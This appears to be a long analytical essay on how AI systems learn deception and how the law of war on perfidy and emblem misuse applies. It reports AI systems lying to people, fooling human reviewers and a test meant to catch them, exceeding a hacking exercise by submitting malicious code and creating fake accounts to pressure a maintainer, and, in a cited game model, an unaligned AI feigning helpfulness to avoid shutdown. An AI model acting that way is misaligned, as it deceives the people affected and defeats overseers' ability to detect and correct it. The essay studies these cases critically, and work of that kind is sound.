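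Games with hidden information provide clearer cases. In the video game *StarCraft II*, players see only part of the map. Park and colleagues write that AlphaStar, a system from Google's DeepMind laboratory, learned to send troops to one area as a distraction while it prepared to attack elsewhere. It outplayed 99.8% of active human players. The poker program Pluribus, built by Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, bluffed professional players into folding by making a large bet without the best cards.

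DeepMind's DeepNash, published in 2022, learned Stratego, a board game in which players hide their pieces' ranks from each other, entirely by playing against itself. In one game against a human, DeepNash used a weak scout to chase a valuable piece, as if the scout were its strongest piece. The human sent a spy, which can defeat the strongest piece but almost nothing else, and lost it. DeepNash won 84% of its online matches against expert players but did not surpass the very best. In 2025, a team led by Samuel Sokota spent a few thousand dollars training a Stratego program that surpassed them by a wide margin. Training a machine to bluff well in a war game no longer requires a large laboratory's budget.

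Deception is part of playing poker or Stratego well. Meta's 2017 negotiation experiment is more informative because honest bargaining was also possible. Mike Lewis and colleagues trained programs to divide a set of items with a partner, each side knowing only its own values for them. The programs learned to feign interest in items worth nothing to them so that they could later "concede" those items in exchange for something they valued. The researchers wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". Park and colleagues note that Schulz and co-authors also found learned deception in a negotiation game in 2023, this time through the agents' actions.

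In two further cases from the same survey, the deception defeated the designers' own purpose. In the first, OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball and rewarded it when human reviewers approved. The reviewers watched from a single camera angle, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The program had no representation of a reviewer or of what a reviewer might believe. Some movements happened to look right, the reviewers approved them, and training made them more frequent.

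The other case involved digital organisms that copied themselves inside a computer. A researcher used a test to remove the ones that multiplied too fast, but the lineages that survived were those that stopped multiplying during the test and resumed afterwards. This was simulated evolution, without a reward, but the logic is similar, because any process that keeps whatever passes a check will also keep whatever only appears to pass it.

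All these examples come from researchers who reported striking cases, so they do not show how often deception arises. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, a collection of text adventures in which players can pursue their goals ethically or unethically, allows a broader comparison. According to Park and colleagues, agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical constraints achieved the most and also behaved unethically most often. The size of that effect depends on how often scheming is rewarded in the stories, and adventure writers tend to reward it generously.

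### What language models take from human writing

Language models can arrive at deception in another way. They learn by predicting the next words in enormous amounts of text, including military histories, spy novels, poker manuals and accounts of fraud. A model given a goal and an obstacle may respond with a trick, as people in such texts often do. Developers then usually train the model further by reinforcement learning, which can make it more likely to repeat any trick that succeeds. Chen and colleagues list both the imitation of data and badly specified rewards among the sources of deception.

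Meta's CICERO, released in 2022, combined a language model with a planning program to play *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and try to conquer Europe. Its makers wanted it to be honest, so they trained it on a "truthful" subset of human games and to write messages that matched the moves it planned. Lewis, who had worked on the negotiation bots, said that CICERO would never intentionally backstab an ally.

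Park and colleagues examined the game transcripts and found otherwise. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone moved there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany so. It won that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. On another occasion its servers failed for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

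Some of CICERO's broken promises could have been true when sent, if the planner later switched to a different plan. Park and colleagues argue that this cannot explain the North Sea episode, because CICERO had planned the attack with Germany before it reassured England. That seems right for this game, although they give no figure for how often such cases occurred. The girlfriend excuse probably came from human players' chat, since it had nothing to do with any move. Training each message to match the current plan did not make the whole system honest, and a broken promise left England just as exposed whether or not it had been true when sent.

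Later models deceived without any training on a particular game. In a 2023 test, the Alignment Research Center asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to hire a person online to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether GPT-4 was a robot, and it replied that it had a vision impairment. An evaluator had given it hints when it got stuck, but nobody had suggested lying. In an experiment by Thilo Hagendorff, a model had to tell a burglar which of two rooms held the more valuable item. GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room 98.33% of the time. Most people would approve of that lie, and GPT-4 had only two answers to choose from, so the result shows that it can deceive more than that it tends to.

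*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) put newer models in a setting closer to war. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation in writing, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public announcement and a private action. The models had 30 possible actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which they saw described in words, without numbers.

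Claude's actions matched its announcements 72% of the time, GPT-5.2's 75% and Gemini's 50%. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions roughly matched its announcements in 84% of cases. Of its actions ranging from a nuclear demonstration to a limited nuclear strike, 70% went further than it had announced. The models also wrote about misleading their rivals, as in this example: "State Beta may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit". Payne thinks they probably acquired these abilities from human writing, through the strategic literature and habits embedded in language itself.

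The design made deception easy because the models announced and chose their actions separately, and the two could differ. Payne counts an action as a match if it lies within 50 points of the announcement on a hidden scale that runs up to 1,000. The military options short of nuclear weapons are 10 points apart, so an attack several steps more severe than the announced one still counts as a match. Most of the nuclear options are at least 75 points apart, so a difference of a single step usually counts as a mismatch. If Payne used the same threshold throughout, it explains part of the contrast between Claude's reliability at low stakes and its unreliability at high ones.

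It is also unclear how much the announcements deceived anyone. According to an appendix, neither side saw the other's announcement until both had moved, so a false one could mislead the rival only on later turns, by shaping the announcer's reputation. In Payne's most dramatic example, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint and then launched a nuclear strike on the nineteenth. This is weaker evidence of deception than it looks, because GPT-5.2 had announced that strike, and a random accident built into the simulation turned it into all-out war. The turn before is a better example of a bluff, because GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional attack.

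The experiment is still good evidence that language models will plan to mislead an enemy when a military task gives them the opportunity, though it is not evidence that they would break the law of war in doing so. Announcing a smaller attack than the one intended is normally a lawful ruse, and the models' list of actions did not include faking a surrender or misusing an emblem. Their behavior also depended heavily on circumstances. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline against the other two models, mostly because it held back, but it became far more aggressive in games with a deadline and won 75% of them.

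### A deception that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs, and in ten of them an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten involved Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in all, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other involved an OpenAI model.

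In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing a difficult task. AISI says this was the first time it had seen such risks appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

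The test conditions contributed to this behaviour. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed to be told. In some runs, a faulty task description also made the exercise look impossible to solve as intended. The faulty description cannot be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

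In October, AISI (2026) published a second investigation, which looked at failures of alignment, meaning failures to act as people intend and within the limits they set. For the technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

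Ten runs under unusual conditions cannot show how often models do this in ordinary use, and AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. But no rule of the exercise called for fake people, so the incident answers an objection that applies to every game described above, that models deceive only where the rules invite it. The model adopted false identities because a human stood between it and its goal. It invented those identities and did not borrow any that the law of war protects.

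### The server that poses as the Red Cross

Kwik and Wiese's article for the Lieber Institute describes how a military system might take that further step. The scenario is hypothetical, and they report no agent that has done this.

An army gives a cyber-defence agent the goal of minimising successful attacks on its network, and lets it learn by trial and error. The agent can create decoys, including fake systems that appear to belong to another organisation. It may learn from past data that attackers hit the ICRC's systems less often than others, or from the internet that the ICRC's status provides protection. It then makes the servers it defends look like the ICRC's, and attackers who respect the law leave them alone. The agent's operators neither ordered nor foresaw this, but Kwik and Wiese argue that the ban on misusing protective signs would still apply.

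Each step is plausible because other systems have already demonstrated the abilities it needs. Reinforcement learning finds disguises that work, and language models pick up ideas from text. But the scenario depends on several conditions holding at once. The agent must be free to choose what its decoys look like. If it can select only from a list of approved disguises, it can time them well but cannot add the Red Cross. An agent that learns purely by trial and error must also meet attackers, real or simulated, who spare the ICRC. Kwik and Wiese are careful to specify a "law-abiding opponent", but many hackers do not care whom they attack. An agent built on a language model could learn without such attackers, since the idea of using the Red Cross as a disguise is already in its training text.

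If the disguise did work, the operators might not notice it. They would see fewer attacks, which is what they had asked for, and attackers who spared what looked like a Red Cross server would have no reason to complain about it. To discover the disguise, someone would have to look at what the decoys displayed.

None of these studies documents a military system in service that invented a forbidden deception. Their evidence comes from games, simulations and tests, and the one incident that reached real people involved a civilian evaluation. An army that found such behaviour in its own system would have strong reasons to keep it secret, so its absence from this research is only weak evidence that it has never happened.

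## Whether a machine can be the victim of perfidy

A system learns to deceive whatever it trains against. Suppose the simulated enemy in the convoy example chooses its targets with a classifier, a program that sorts what a sensor detects into categories such as "tank" or "ambulance". The convoy software earns its reward by fooling the classifier, even if no person ever looks at the trucks. But Article 37 refers to inviting "the confidence of an adversary to lead him to believe" something about legal protection. If only people can have that confidence, the ban on perfidy does not cover the deceptions that a learning system is most likely to find.

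Kwik and Wiese, writing for the Lieber Institute, reason that misusing a protected sign is itself a violation, so the ban applies whether the sign deceives a person or a program. The dispute over whether a machine can be the victim of perfidy therefore matters most for deceptions that use no protected sign, such as copying an ambulance's shape or raising empty hands, and for whether a court can punish anyone for the deaths.

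### The case for requiring a human

Lawyers first debated this question in relation to medical devices. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study in which an international group of experts applied existing law to cyber operations, discusses an attack through a pacemaker. Price (2020), a US Marine Corps lawyer, builds on this example by imagining an enemy that sends malicious software to the pacemakers of defence officials. The pacemakers accept it as an update from the manufacturer and later fail, killing some of the officials. Most of the Tallinn experts considered this kind of attack perfidy, but the others did not, because no person's confidence was involved. *Scenario 15*, published by CCDCOE, a NATO cyber defence centre, describes a similar case in which hackers pose as a medical provider to a commander's insulin pump and give the commander a fatal overdose. It also leaves open whether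 such an attack is perfidy.

Price sides with the minority, partly because of the wording of the law. Article 37 covers killing, injuring or capturing an adversary, and nobody can kill or injure an object. The International Criminal Court's Elements of Crimes refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons", and so does the American law on military commissions. A pacemaker has no beliefs about the law; it installs any update that meets certain conditions.

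Price also argues that fooling a device does not undermine the rule's purpose, which is to let enemies trust each other's offers to talk or surrender. Without that trust, wars could end only in annihilation. Armies are expected to guard their passwords, which an enemy may lawfully use, and Price thinks they should guard their computers in the same way.

The last argument is practical. Private companies own more than 90% of the networks that make up cyberspace, and malicious code avoids detection by resembling the civilian code around it. If fooling a program in this way were perfidy, states would have to give up most of their cyber weapons. Price expects they would ignore the rule.

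Price admits that this position has odd results. Suppose one pacemaker installs updates automatically and another asks its owner to approve them on a phone. The same malicious update kills both owners, but only the second death could be perfidy, because only the second owner was fooled. Malware that switches off the approval step before installing itself would also fall outside the rule. Price answers that perfidy is wrong because it betrays trust, and that the officials killed were lawful targets anyway.

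The pacemaker suits Price's argument because nothing in its software concerns legal protection, but some weapons' software does respond to signs of it. In *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, Velenczei discusses a case from William Boothby, a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force. An enemy shows a white flag to a weapon programmed to hold fire when it detects one, then uses the pause to attack soldiers. Velenczei doubted in 2025 that the weapon could form the belief that Article 37 requires, and found the case easier if a person operates the weapon remotely, because the trick then fools the operator.

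### Functional reliance

Velenczei has since changed position, arguing with White and Kwik in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) that existing law already covers the deliberate deception of machines. Kwik has also changed position, having written in 2024 that "adversary" probably meant a human and that a machine only executes its programming.

White and colleagues accept that a program neither believes nor trusts, and propose to ask instead what a signal makes it do. A system functionally relies on a signal if it classifies something as protected and therefore withholds an otherwise lawful attack. Machine-to-machine perfidy then has four parts. One side simulates a cue of protected status, aims it at the enemy's recognition system, causes that system to hold back as the law requires, and exploits the restraint to harm people. They limit the idea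 to deceptions that people intended, and leave aside those that a system discovers without anyone foreseeing them.

Their main argument is that a false signal makes real signals of protection less reliable, whether a person or a machine receives it. They also suggest treating a program that stands in for a human decision as an extension of that decision. The second argument answers Price better, because it means the enemy has betrayed a person's trust. A commander who sets a gun to hold fire when it detects medical codes has decided in advance to trust those codes.

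Price already accepts that the person deceived and the person killed can be different. In an example from the *Tallinn Manual*, an army e-mails a false offer of surrender and ambushes the unit that comes to accept it. This is perfidy even if nobody in the unit knew about the e-mail. The commander of the automatic gun, however, trusted medical codes in general but formed no belief about the particular vehicle that sent one. It is unclear whether the words "lead him to believe" cover this kind of general trust.

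The ban on perfidy may apply more broadly to states than to individuals. States commonly interpret the law of war in light of its purpose. But Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires judges to construe crimes strictly and forbids them to extend a crime by analogy, and the Elements of Crimes refer to persons. So a state might violate Article 37 of Additional Protocol I by fooling a targeting program even though the International Criminal Court could not convict anyone of perfidy for it.

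### A convoy that broadcasts medical codes

White and colleagues test their view on a convoy of uncrewed vehicles driving along a contested road at dusk. The vehicles transmit recognised humanitarian codes, move like an evacuation convoy and match entries in a registry of protected vehicles. The defenders' surveillance program classifies them as medical and recommends holding fire. A second program, which controls the weapons, follows the recommendation. Minutes later the vehicles release loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target), which kill some of the defenders.

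If the law reserves the codes for medical transports, the convoy's users broke the rules on protected signals as soon as the vehicles sent them. Under functional reliance, they also committed perfidy if they meant to exploit the defenders' restraint. On Price's view, the attack was perfidy only if the codes fooled a person, such as an officer who saw the word "medical" on a screen and agreed to hold fire. An exchange between the two programs alone would not qualify, even though the same codes led to the same deaths. As armies take people out of such decisions, Price's reading would make the ban on perfidy cover less and less, without any state having agreed to the change.

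Requiring a human to have been deceived may also leave prosecutors with nothing to charge. The Rome Statute's separate crime of misusing protected signs covers "the distinctive emblems of the Geneva Conventions" but does not mention electronic signals. If a court imposed that requirement and read the separate crime narrowly, the convoy's users would have broken the law of war without committing either crime.

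Suppose the defenders' position contains only sensors and automatic guns, and the drones destroy them. Neither side of the dispute would call this perfidy, because both require harm to people. The convoy is still unlawful because it sent the codes. If it had only moved like a medical evacuation, without sending any codes, it would probably have been a lawful trick.

The two versions are harder to separate if the guns were protecting soldiers. If the drones destroy the guns and infantry then overrun a barracks behind them, lawyers could argue about whether the deception was the proximate cause of the deaths or injuries, as the *Tallinn Manual* requires for perfidy. CCDCOE's analysis of another case suggests that indirect deaths may count. In that case, hackers use a Red Cross app to announce a false distribution of aid, and the crowd blocks a bridge that the enemy's reinforcements need. CCDCOE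 finds that the resulting deaths across the river arguably meet the harm requirement, but that the act is not perfidy because the message deceived civilians, not the enemy.

Christie and co-authors apply the requirement of human harm to surrender. They conclude that soldiers may pretend to surrender to an armed robot in order to destroy it, even if a distant operator controls it, because the operator is in no danger of death, injury or capture. That follows from Article 37, but Article 38 still forbids the soldiers to use a white flag to fake the surrender. Christie and co-authors also consider it perfidy for a robot to pretend to be wrecked and then attack the soldiers who come to inspect it. This is doubtful, since soldiers approaching a wrecked machine are not relying on any legal protection.

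### Signals that only a machine recognises

A signal may mean nothing to people and still cause the enemy's classifier to report a medical convoy. White and colleagues give the examples of a broadcast that sounds like random noise and network traffic whose technical details a program has learned to associate with a humanitarian organisation. Neither displays a protected sign, so the ban on misusing those signs does not clearly apply. If perfidy requires deceiving a human, the ban on perfidy does not apply either, and the signal is a lawful ruse even if soldiers die as a result.

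White and colleagues would treat such a signal like a false emblem if someone deliberately designed it to make the enemy's system grant protection and then exploited that protection. Price would keep the perfidy rule as it is and extend the emblem rule to images intended to look like a protected emblem to a machine. Price's solution would cover attacks that destroy only robots, since the emblem rule requires no victim, but states would have to agree on new law. It would not help people who are protected without an emblem, such as civilians and soldiers trying to surrender.

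Functional reliance can make perfidy hard to distinguish from camouflage. If a net over a tank makes a classifier output "tree", the gun holds fire because no target has been detected, and the net is ordinary camouflage. If the output is "ambulance", the gun holds fire because the law protects ambulances. But some classifiers may output only "target" or "not a target", and then nobody can tell which reason applied. Price raises the same difficulty about malicious code, which can hardly hide in a civilian network without looking civilian.

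The deceiving side may also not know how the enemy's machine has classified its forces. *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Kwik, Lieber Institute, 2024) imagines soldiers whose sunglasses cause an enemy's autonomous tank to classify them as ICRC staff. Their own engineers cannot see the tank's output, so they know only that the tank ignores anyone who wears the sunglasses. Users of the convoy software that flashes its lights to turn drones away would likewise not know why the drones turned away. It would be hard to say that they intended to abuse legal protection, but they would benefit from such abuse every time the deception worked.

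Whether such a signal endangers real ambulances depends on how the enemy can respond. If the signal resembles nothing an ambulance does, engineers may be able to retrain the classifier to ignore it and still recognise ambulances. If it copies the way ambulances move or flash their lights, a classifier retrained to reject it will also stop recognising real ambulances. The second kind of signal does the damage that the law on false emblems exists to prevent, so the case for prohibiting it is much stronger. Even the first kind could do harm, because an army under attack might switch off its protection for medical vehicles until engineers had retrained the classifier.

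### The compliance paradox

Suppose one army's guns hold fire whenever they receive a medical code, and another army's guns ignore such codes. An enemy who fakes the code gets past the first army's guns but gains nothing against the second's. The more faithfully an army builds its systems to respect protected status, the easier those systems are to exploit, which White and colleagues call the compliance paradox. If the law allows this exploitation, armies have a strong reason to build systems that give less weight to protected status.

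Human soldiers have always faced this problem, but automation makes it worse. A false ambulance may fool one sentry and not the next, but identical programs tend to make the same mistake. A trick that works once can therefore work against a whole fleet, and the deceiving army can copy it to all its vehicles. Boothby has pointed out that machines are not moved by fear or by the sight of wounded people, which might make them harder to fool. White and colleagues reply that an enemy can exploit a machine's consistency instead.

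The paradox is a good argument for prohibiting the deception somewhere in the law, though not necessarily as perfidy. It also shows a drawback of the rule on surrender that Christie and co-authors describe. If soldiers may lawfully fake surrender to a robot, an army that builds robots able to accept surrender will lose some of them to the trick. It will then be tempted to build robots that keep shooting, which will endanger soldiers who sincerely want to surrender. The law does not allow this response. Christie and co-authors write that a weapon unable to handle a surrender must at least cease fire and report to its commanders. But an army losing expensive robots has a reason to interpret that duty narrowly.

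Authentication could ease the problem for some signals. The ICRC is developing an Authenticated Digital Emblem based on digital certificates, and Kwik and Wiese think a cyber-defence agent is extremely unlikely to be able to fake it. A hospital's server can carry such a certificate, but the method doesn't extend to physical gestures such as a soldier raising his hands to surrender.

### When the deceived machine shoots civilians

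A deceived weapon may also fire at the wrong target. In his 2026 essay *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to US Cyber Command, considers generative AI that produces false radar, heat and sound signatures to mislead enemy sensors. If the enemy's targeting system wrongly locates a tank battalion in a village and its missiles kill the residents, it could be unclear who is responsible for the deaths. Corn notes that the problem is older than AI. On D-Day, the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over inhabited parts of Normandy to draw German forces away from the beaches.

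Under Rule 45 of the Oslo Manual, a 2020 restatement of the law by experts, anyone who seizes control of an enemy weapon becomes responsible for its use, to the extent of that control and for as long as it lasts. Someone who hijacks a drone and flies it into a hospital has therefore attacked the hospital. Boothby takes a similar view in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026). If an army deflects a missile without choosing a new target for it, the army that fired it is probably still the attacker. Boothby expects the cases in between to be difficult.

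False signatures usually fall in between, because they influence what a weapon hits without giving anyone control over it. Kwik illustrates this with a fictional massacre. An occupier's enemy has toy turtles handed out at a market in an occupied town so that the occupier's automatic guns will mistake them for rifles and kill civilians, and dozens of villagers die. Researchers at MIT have made a real turtle that Google's image classifier classified as a rifle. Kwik concludes that handing out the toys was itself an attack on civilians, carried out through the occupier's guns. This approach depends on what the deceivers wanted and could foresee, and Kwik would give them an attacker's duties even if they foresaw the deaths without intending them.

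Corn worries that treating deception as control could relieve the deceived army of its duty to take precautions. That would be a bad result, but it does not necessarily follow. Kwik holds that both armies keep their duties, so the army that fires must still check its targets and monitor its systems.

Suppose software chooses where to project false tanks and is rewarded for each enemy missile that misses a real one. The reward is no higher if the false tanks are kept away from houses, and a village may be the best place for them if the enemy expects tanks to shelter there. The software's users may not have thought about the villagers, but they could easily have foreseen where the missiles would land. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, so the users must keep the false tanks out of the village, whichever army counts as the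 attacker.

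## Intent and responsibility when no person planned the deception

Two states that have joined both Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute are at war, and one of them sends uncrewed supply trucks down a contested road. Each truck carries a gun and has electronic side panels that change colour to match the landscape. The control software learned in simulation, earning a reward for every truck that arrived undamaged. As one truck nears an enemy checkpoint, its panels show a red cross. The guards lower their rifles and wave it through, and the truck's gun kills three of them.

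A human driver who put up a red cross and then opened fire on the guards would plainly have committed perfidy, because the driver would have intended to betray their confidence. Henderson and colleagues stress that the rule covers only deliberate action, and follow the legal scholar Nils Melzer in treating the deliberate creation of good faith as the essence of perfidy. The guards trusted the truck as they would have trusted a driver, but perhaps nobody in the army that sent it thought about red crosses. White, Kwik and Velenczei's Lieber Institute article leaves open what standard of foreseeability or recklessness should apply to people who deploy systems that can discover such tactics.

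### Whether an army can use an emblem without knowing it

The truck also displayed a red cross without any right to it, and that may be a breach even though no one planned it. Kwik and Wiese, writing for the Lieber Institute, point out that older forms of misuse required someone's knowledge and at least tacit approval, so the question of whether anyone must have foreseen the misuse is new. They conclude that foresight is legally irrelevant, but the commentary they rely on addresses only whether the misuse has to deceive anyone. A rule can still require knowledge even if it does not require a result. In many countries, for example, it is a crime to hold counterfeit money even without spending it, but only if the holder knows it is counterfeit.

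The treaty's wording supports them better, because Article 38 does not require misuse of the red cross to be deliberate. The ICRC's online casebook defines misuse of the emblem as any use that IHL does not expressly authorise, and Chatham House, a London policy institute, adds that a competent authority must control how the emblem is used. No authority approved the truck's red cross, so if the army used the emblem at all, its use was improper regardless of what anyone intended.

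The word "use" is harder to interpret. If a shell burst happened to scorch something like a red cross onto a white truck, nobody would say the army had used the emblem. The Case Matrix Network lists the usual examples of improper use, such as firing from an ambulance or turning a marked building into a depot, and these involve people who can see the emblem. The army's lawyers could therefore argue that using a sign requires somebody who knows it is there.

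That argument is probably wrong. The army's own equipment displayed the red cross, and training had kept the display because of its effect on the enemy. Neither is true of the scorch mark. A knowledge requirement would also reward an army for never checking what its panels displayed. So Kwik and Wiese seem to reach the right answer for the red cross, though their reasoning is weak. If the software had shown a white flag and nobody had foreseen it, the same guards would have died, but the army would probably not have breached Article 38.

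### Intent in the machine

Perfidy still requires intent, and one place to look for it is the software. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines an incentive to deceive without mentioning beliefs or intentions.

Their main example is a game between an AI and a human. The AI is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with the human's preferences, and only the AI observes which. It chooses whether to help, and the human then leaves it on or switches it off. The AI gains 1 point for acting according to its type (helping if aligned, refusing if unaligned) and loses 1 otherwise. It also gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if it is switched off. Suppose the human leaves the AI on if it helps and switches it off if it refuses. An unaligned AI then scores 1 − 10 = −9 by refusing and −1 + 10 = 9 by helping, so it helps.

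To test for deception, Ward and colleagues compare this game with one in which the human can see the AI's type. In that version, the human would switch off every unaligned AI, however helpful it was. The AI therefore has an incentive to deceive, because its behaviour changes what the human does only if the human doesn't know its type. The truck's software has the same incentive, because guards who knew what the truck was would shoot at it whatever its panels showed.

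The definition is deliberately broad. It covers omissions, and even cases in which an AI denies a person information it does not have itself. It would also cover a tank crew hiding under a camouflage net. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a narrower definition with three conditions: the system intentionally causes another agent's decision, that agent has a false belief, and the system does not share the belief. All three conditions refer only to behaviour. In this technical sense, a system intends an outcome if the outcome gives it sufficient reason to choose its policy over an alternative.

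The paper illustrates this with a war game. A defender knows whether it is strong or weak, but the attacker sees only whether it holds its ground or retreats. An honest defender holds when strong and retreats when weak, whereas a bluffing defender holds even when weak. To find the bluff's purpose, one fixes the attacker's response at "do not attack" and asks what the defender would do. It would return to the honest policy, because bluffing would gain it nothing. The defender therefore bluffed to prevent the attack.

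An engineer could run the same test on the convoy software from the opening example, whose ambulance disguise raised the trucks' success rate from 70% to 95%. The engineer would rerun the simulation with an enemy that spares ordinary trucks as readily as ambulances. If ordinary trucks then get through 95% of the time too, the disguise adds nothing, so the enemy's restraint toward ambulances was the reason for the disguise. If disguised trucks still do better, perhaps because white paint keeps their engines cool, the deception was at least partly a side effect.

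This is a good test of what a deception is for, but it doesn't establish the intent that Article 37 describes. The simple reward is the same whether a guard holds fire because of the Geneva Conventions or because he has fallen asleep. The engineer could narrow the test by changing why the simulated guards hold fire. But even a perfect match with the legal definition would not make the software answerable. Criminal courts consider intent to decide who deserves blame and whom punishment might deter, and deleting the software does not punish anyone. If a court treated the software as the culprit, that would mostly help the people who trained it.

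### Intent in the people

Lawyers distinguish several states of mind that an officer who sends out the trucks might have. The last column covers the Rome Statute's crime of treacherous killing.

| State of mind | The officer | Enough for treacherous killing? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants the trucks to pass as ambulances and shoot the guards | Yes |
| Knowledge | Does not want this, but is practically certain that it will happen | Arguable |
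| Recklessness | Sees a real risk of it and accepts the risk | Probably not |
| Negligence | Never saw the risk, though a careful officer would have | No |

The International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes* restate the general rule in Article 30 of the statute that a crime requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different requirement. Under that article, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2014 the court's appeals judges interpreted the quoted words as requiring virtual certainty, which excludes recklessness. Such awareness may not be enough for treacherous killing, because that crime also requires that the perpetrator "intended to betray" the victim's confidence. A court could treat the betrayal as a consequence under Article 30, so that awareness of its virtual certainty would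 be enough, or it could require that the perpetrator actually wanted to betray the victim.

The separate crime of misusing the red cross is easier to prove against an officer who knows about the panels. It requires use of the emblem for purposes directly related to hostilities, a resulting death or serious injury, and knowledge that the conduct *could* have that result, but no intent to betray. The perpetrator must also have known, or "should have known", that the use was prohibited. A footnote explains that this phrase refers only to illegality, so it does not cover ignorance of the facts. An officer who knows that a truck is showing a red cross therefore cannot plead ignorance of the law, but one who doesn't know it is showing one is covered by the general rule and has probably committed no crime. For the UN's emblem, the prosecutor must prove that the accused actually knew the use was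 illegal.

National courts might go a little further. Perfidious use of the emblem is a grave breach of Additional Protocol I if someone commits it wilfully and it causes death or serious injury, and the ICRC's 1987 commentary counts recklessness, but not negligence, as wilful. But perfidious use also requires an intent to betray, and accepting a risk that software will betray someone is not naturally described as intending it. Ordinary manslaughter law will rarely cover these deaths, because the guards were enemy soldiers whom the army could lawfully kill by other means.

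Command responsibility covers some people who failed to notice, but only if somebody in the forces under their control committed a crime. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders can be guilty of crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. If a technician in the unit knew about the red crosses and kept sending the trucks out, the technician may be guilty, and so may a commander who should have found out. If no person knew, no subordinate committed a crime for which the commander could be responsible. The truck itself cannot commit the crime, because it is not capable of the intent and knowledge that the crime requires.

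Castellanos-Jankiewicz expects the same result for autonomous weapons in general. He writes that a commander whose system kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching is unlikely to face prosecution, since criminal law requires human intent tied to a specific attack. He observes that the operators in the Zaporizhzhia drone deaths chose a category of target, not a victim. He proposes a treaty with enforceable duties for states and liability for the companies that build the weapons, which the draft before the Geneva talks did not address. Such a treaty is not close, as Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

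### Responsibility of the state

States can be responsible without a criminal trial. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body that codifies international law, set out the general rules in its articles on state responsibility. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct legally attributed to it breaches one of its obligations. The articles contain no general requirement of fault. According to the Commission's commentary, unless the breached rule has a mental element, "it is only the act of a State that matters, independently of any intention".

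The state is responsible for the truck's behaviour because its soldiers deployed it. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes each party responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". The article covers the truck, which is not a person, through the soldiers who deployed it. The International Law Commission confirms that states are also responsible for soldiers who disobey orders. It would be strange if software that exceeded its instructions gave the state a better excuse than a disobedient soldier does.

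The state might plead force majeure, a defence for unforeseen events beyond its control that make it materially impossible to comply. The plea would almost certainly fail. A state cannot use this defence if it helped to cause the situation or assumed the risk of it, and this army chose to train software that finds its own tactics. The army could also have complied by switching the panels off.

The state is responsible for the misuse of the red cross because the rule against it does not require intent. Perfidy does require intent, and the treaty leaves unclear whether to judge that intent from outward conduct. If the test is the attacker's actual state of mind, and no person had the intent, there was no perfidy. If a court judges from outward conduct, it could look at the whole sequence, in which the truck showed a red cross, the guards trusted it and the gun fired.

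An outside view has to allow for accidents, such as a truck that shows a red cross because of a faulty panel and then fires because a guard dropped a grenade. The causal test could distinguish that case from a policy that showed the cross so that the guards would come within range. But a court that used the test this way would attribute to a state an intent that no human held, and even White, Kwik and Velenczei do not go that far. As the law stands, the state has probably breached Article 38 but not Article 37.

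The same reasoning applies to the cyber-defence agent that disguises servers as the Red Cross's. If the decoys display the emblem, the state breaches Article 38 as soon as they appear, even if no operator has looked at them. The breach continues as long as the emblem stays up, and the state must take it down and repair any harm. The disguise is not perfidy, because nobody intended a betrayal and nobody was killed, injured or captured. It is not a crime under the Rome Statute either, because it caused no death or serious injury.

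The law is weakest when a deception uses no emblem. If the truck had copied only the shape and colours of an ambulance, Article 38 would not clearly apply, and Article 37 would not clearly apply without human intent. The guards would still have died because they obeyed the law, but neither of these main rules on deception would clearly make the state responsible for their deaths. The state might still have failed in its duty to review new weapons.

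### Three versions of the checkpoint

*The developers wanted the deception.* Suppose they raised the reward whenever a simulated guard mistook the truck for an ambulance, and raised it again when the gun then hit that guard. They never mentioned panels or red crosses, and the software found the disguise on its own. This is still perfidy, because people who set out to get guards killed by making them trust an ambulance intend the betrayal, even if they leave the method to a machine.

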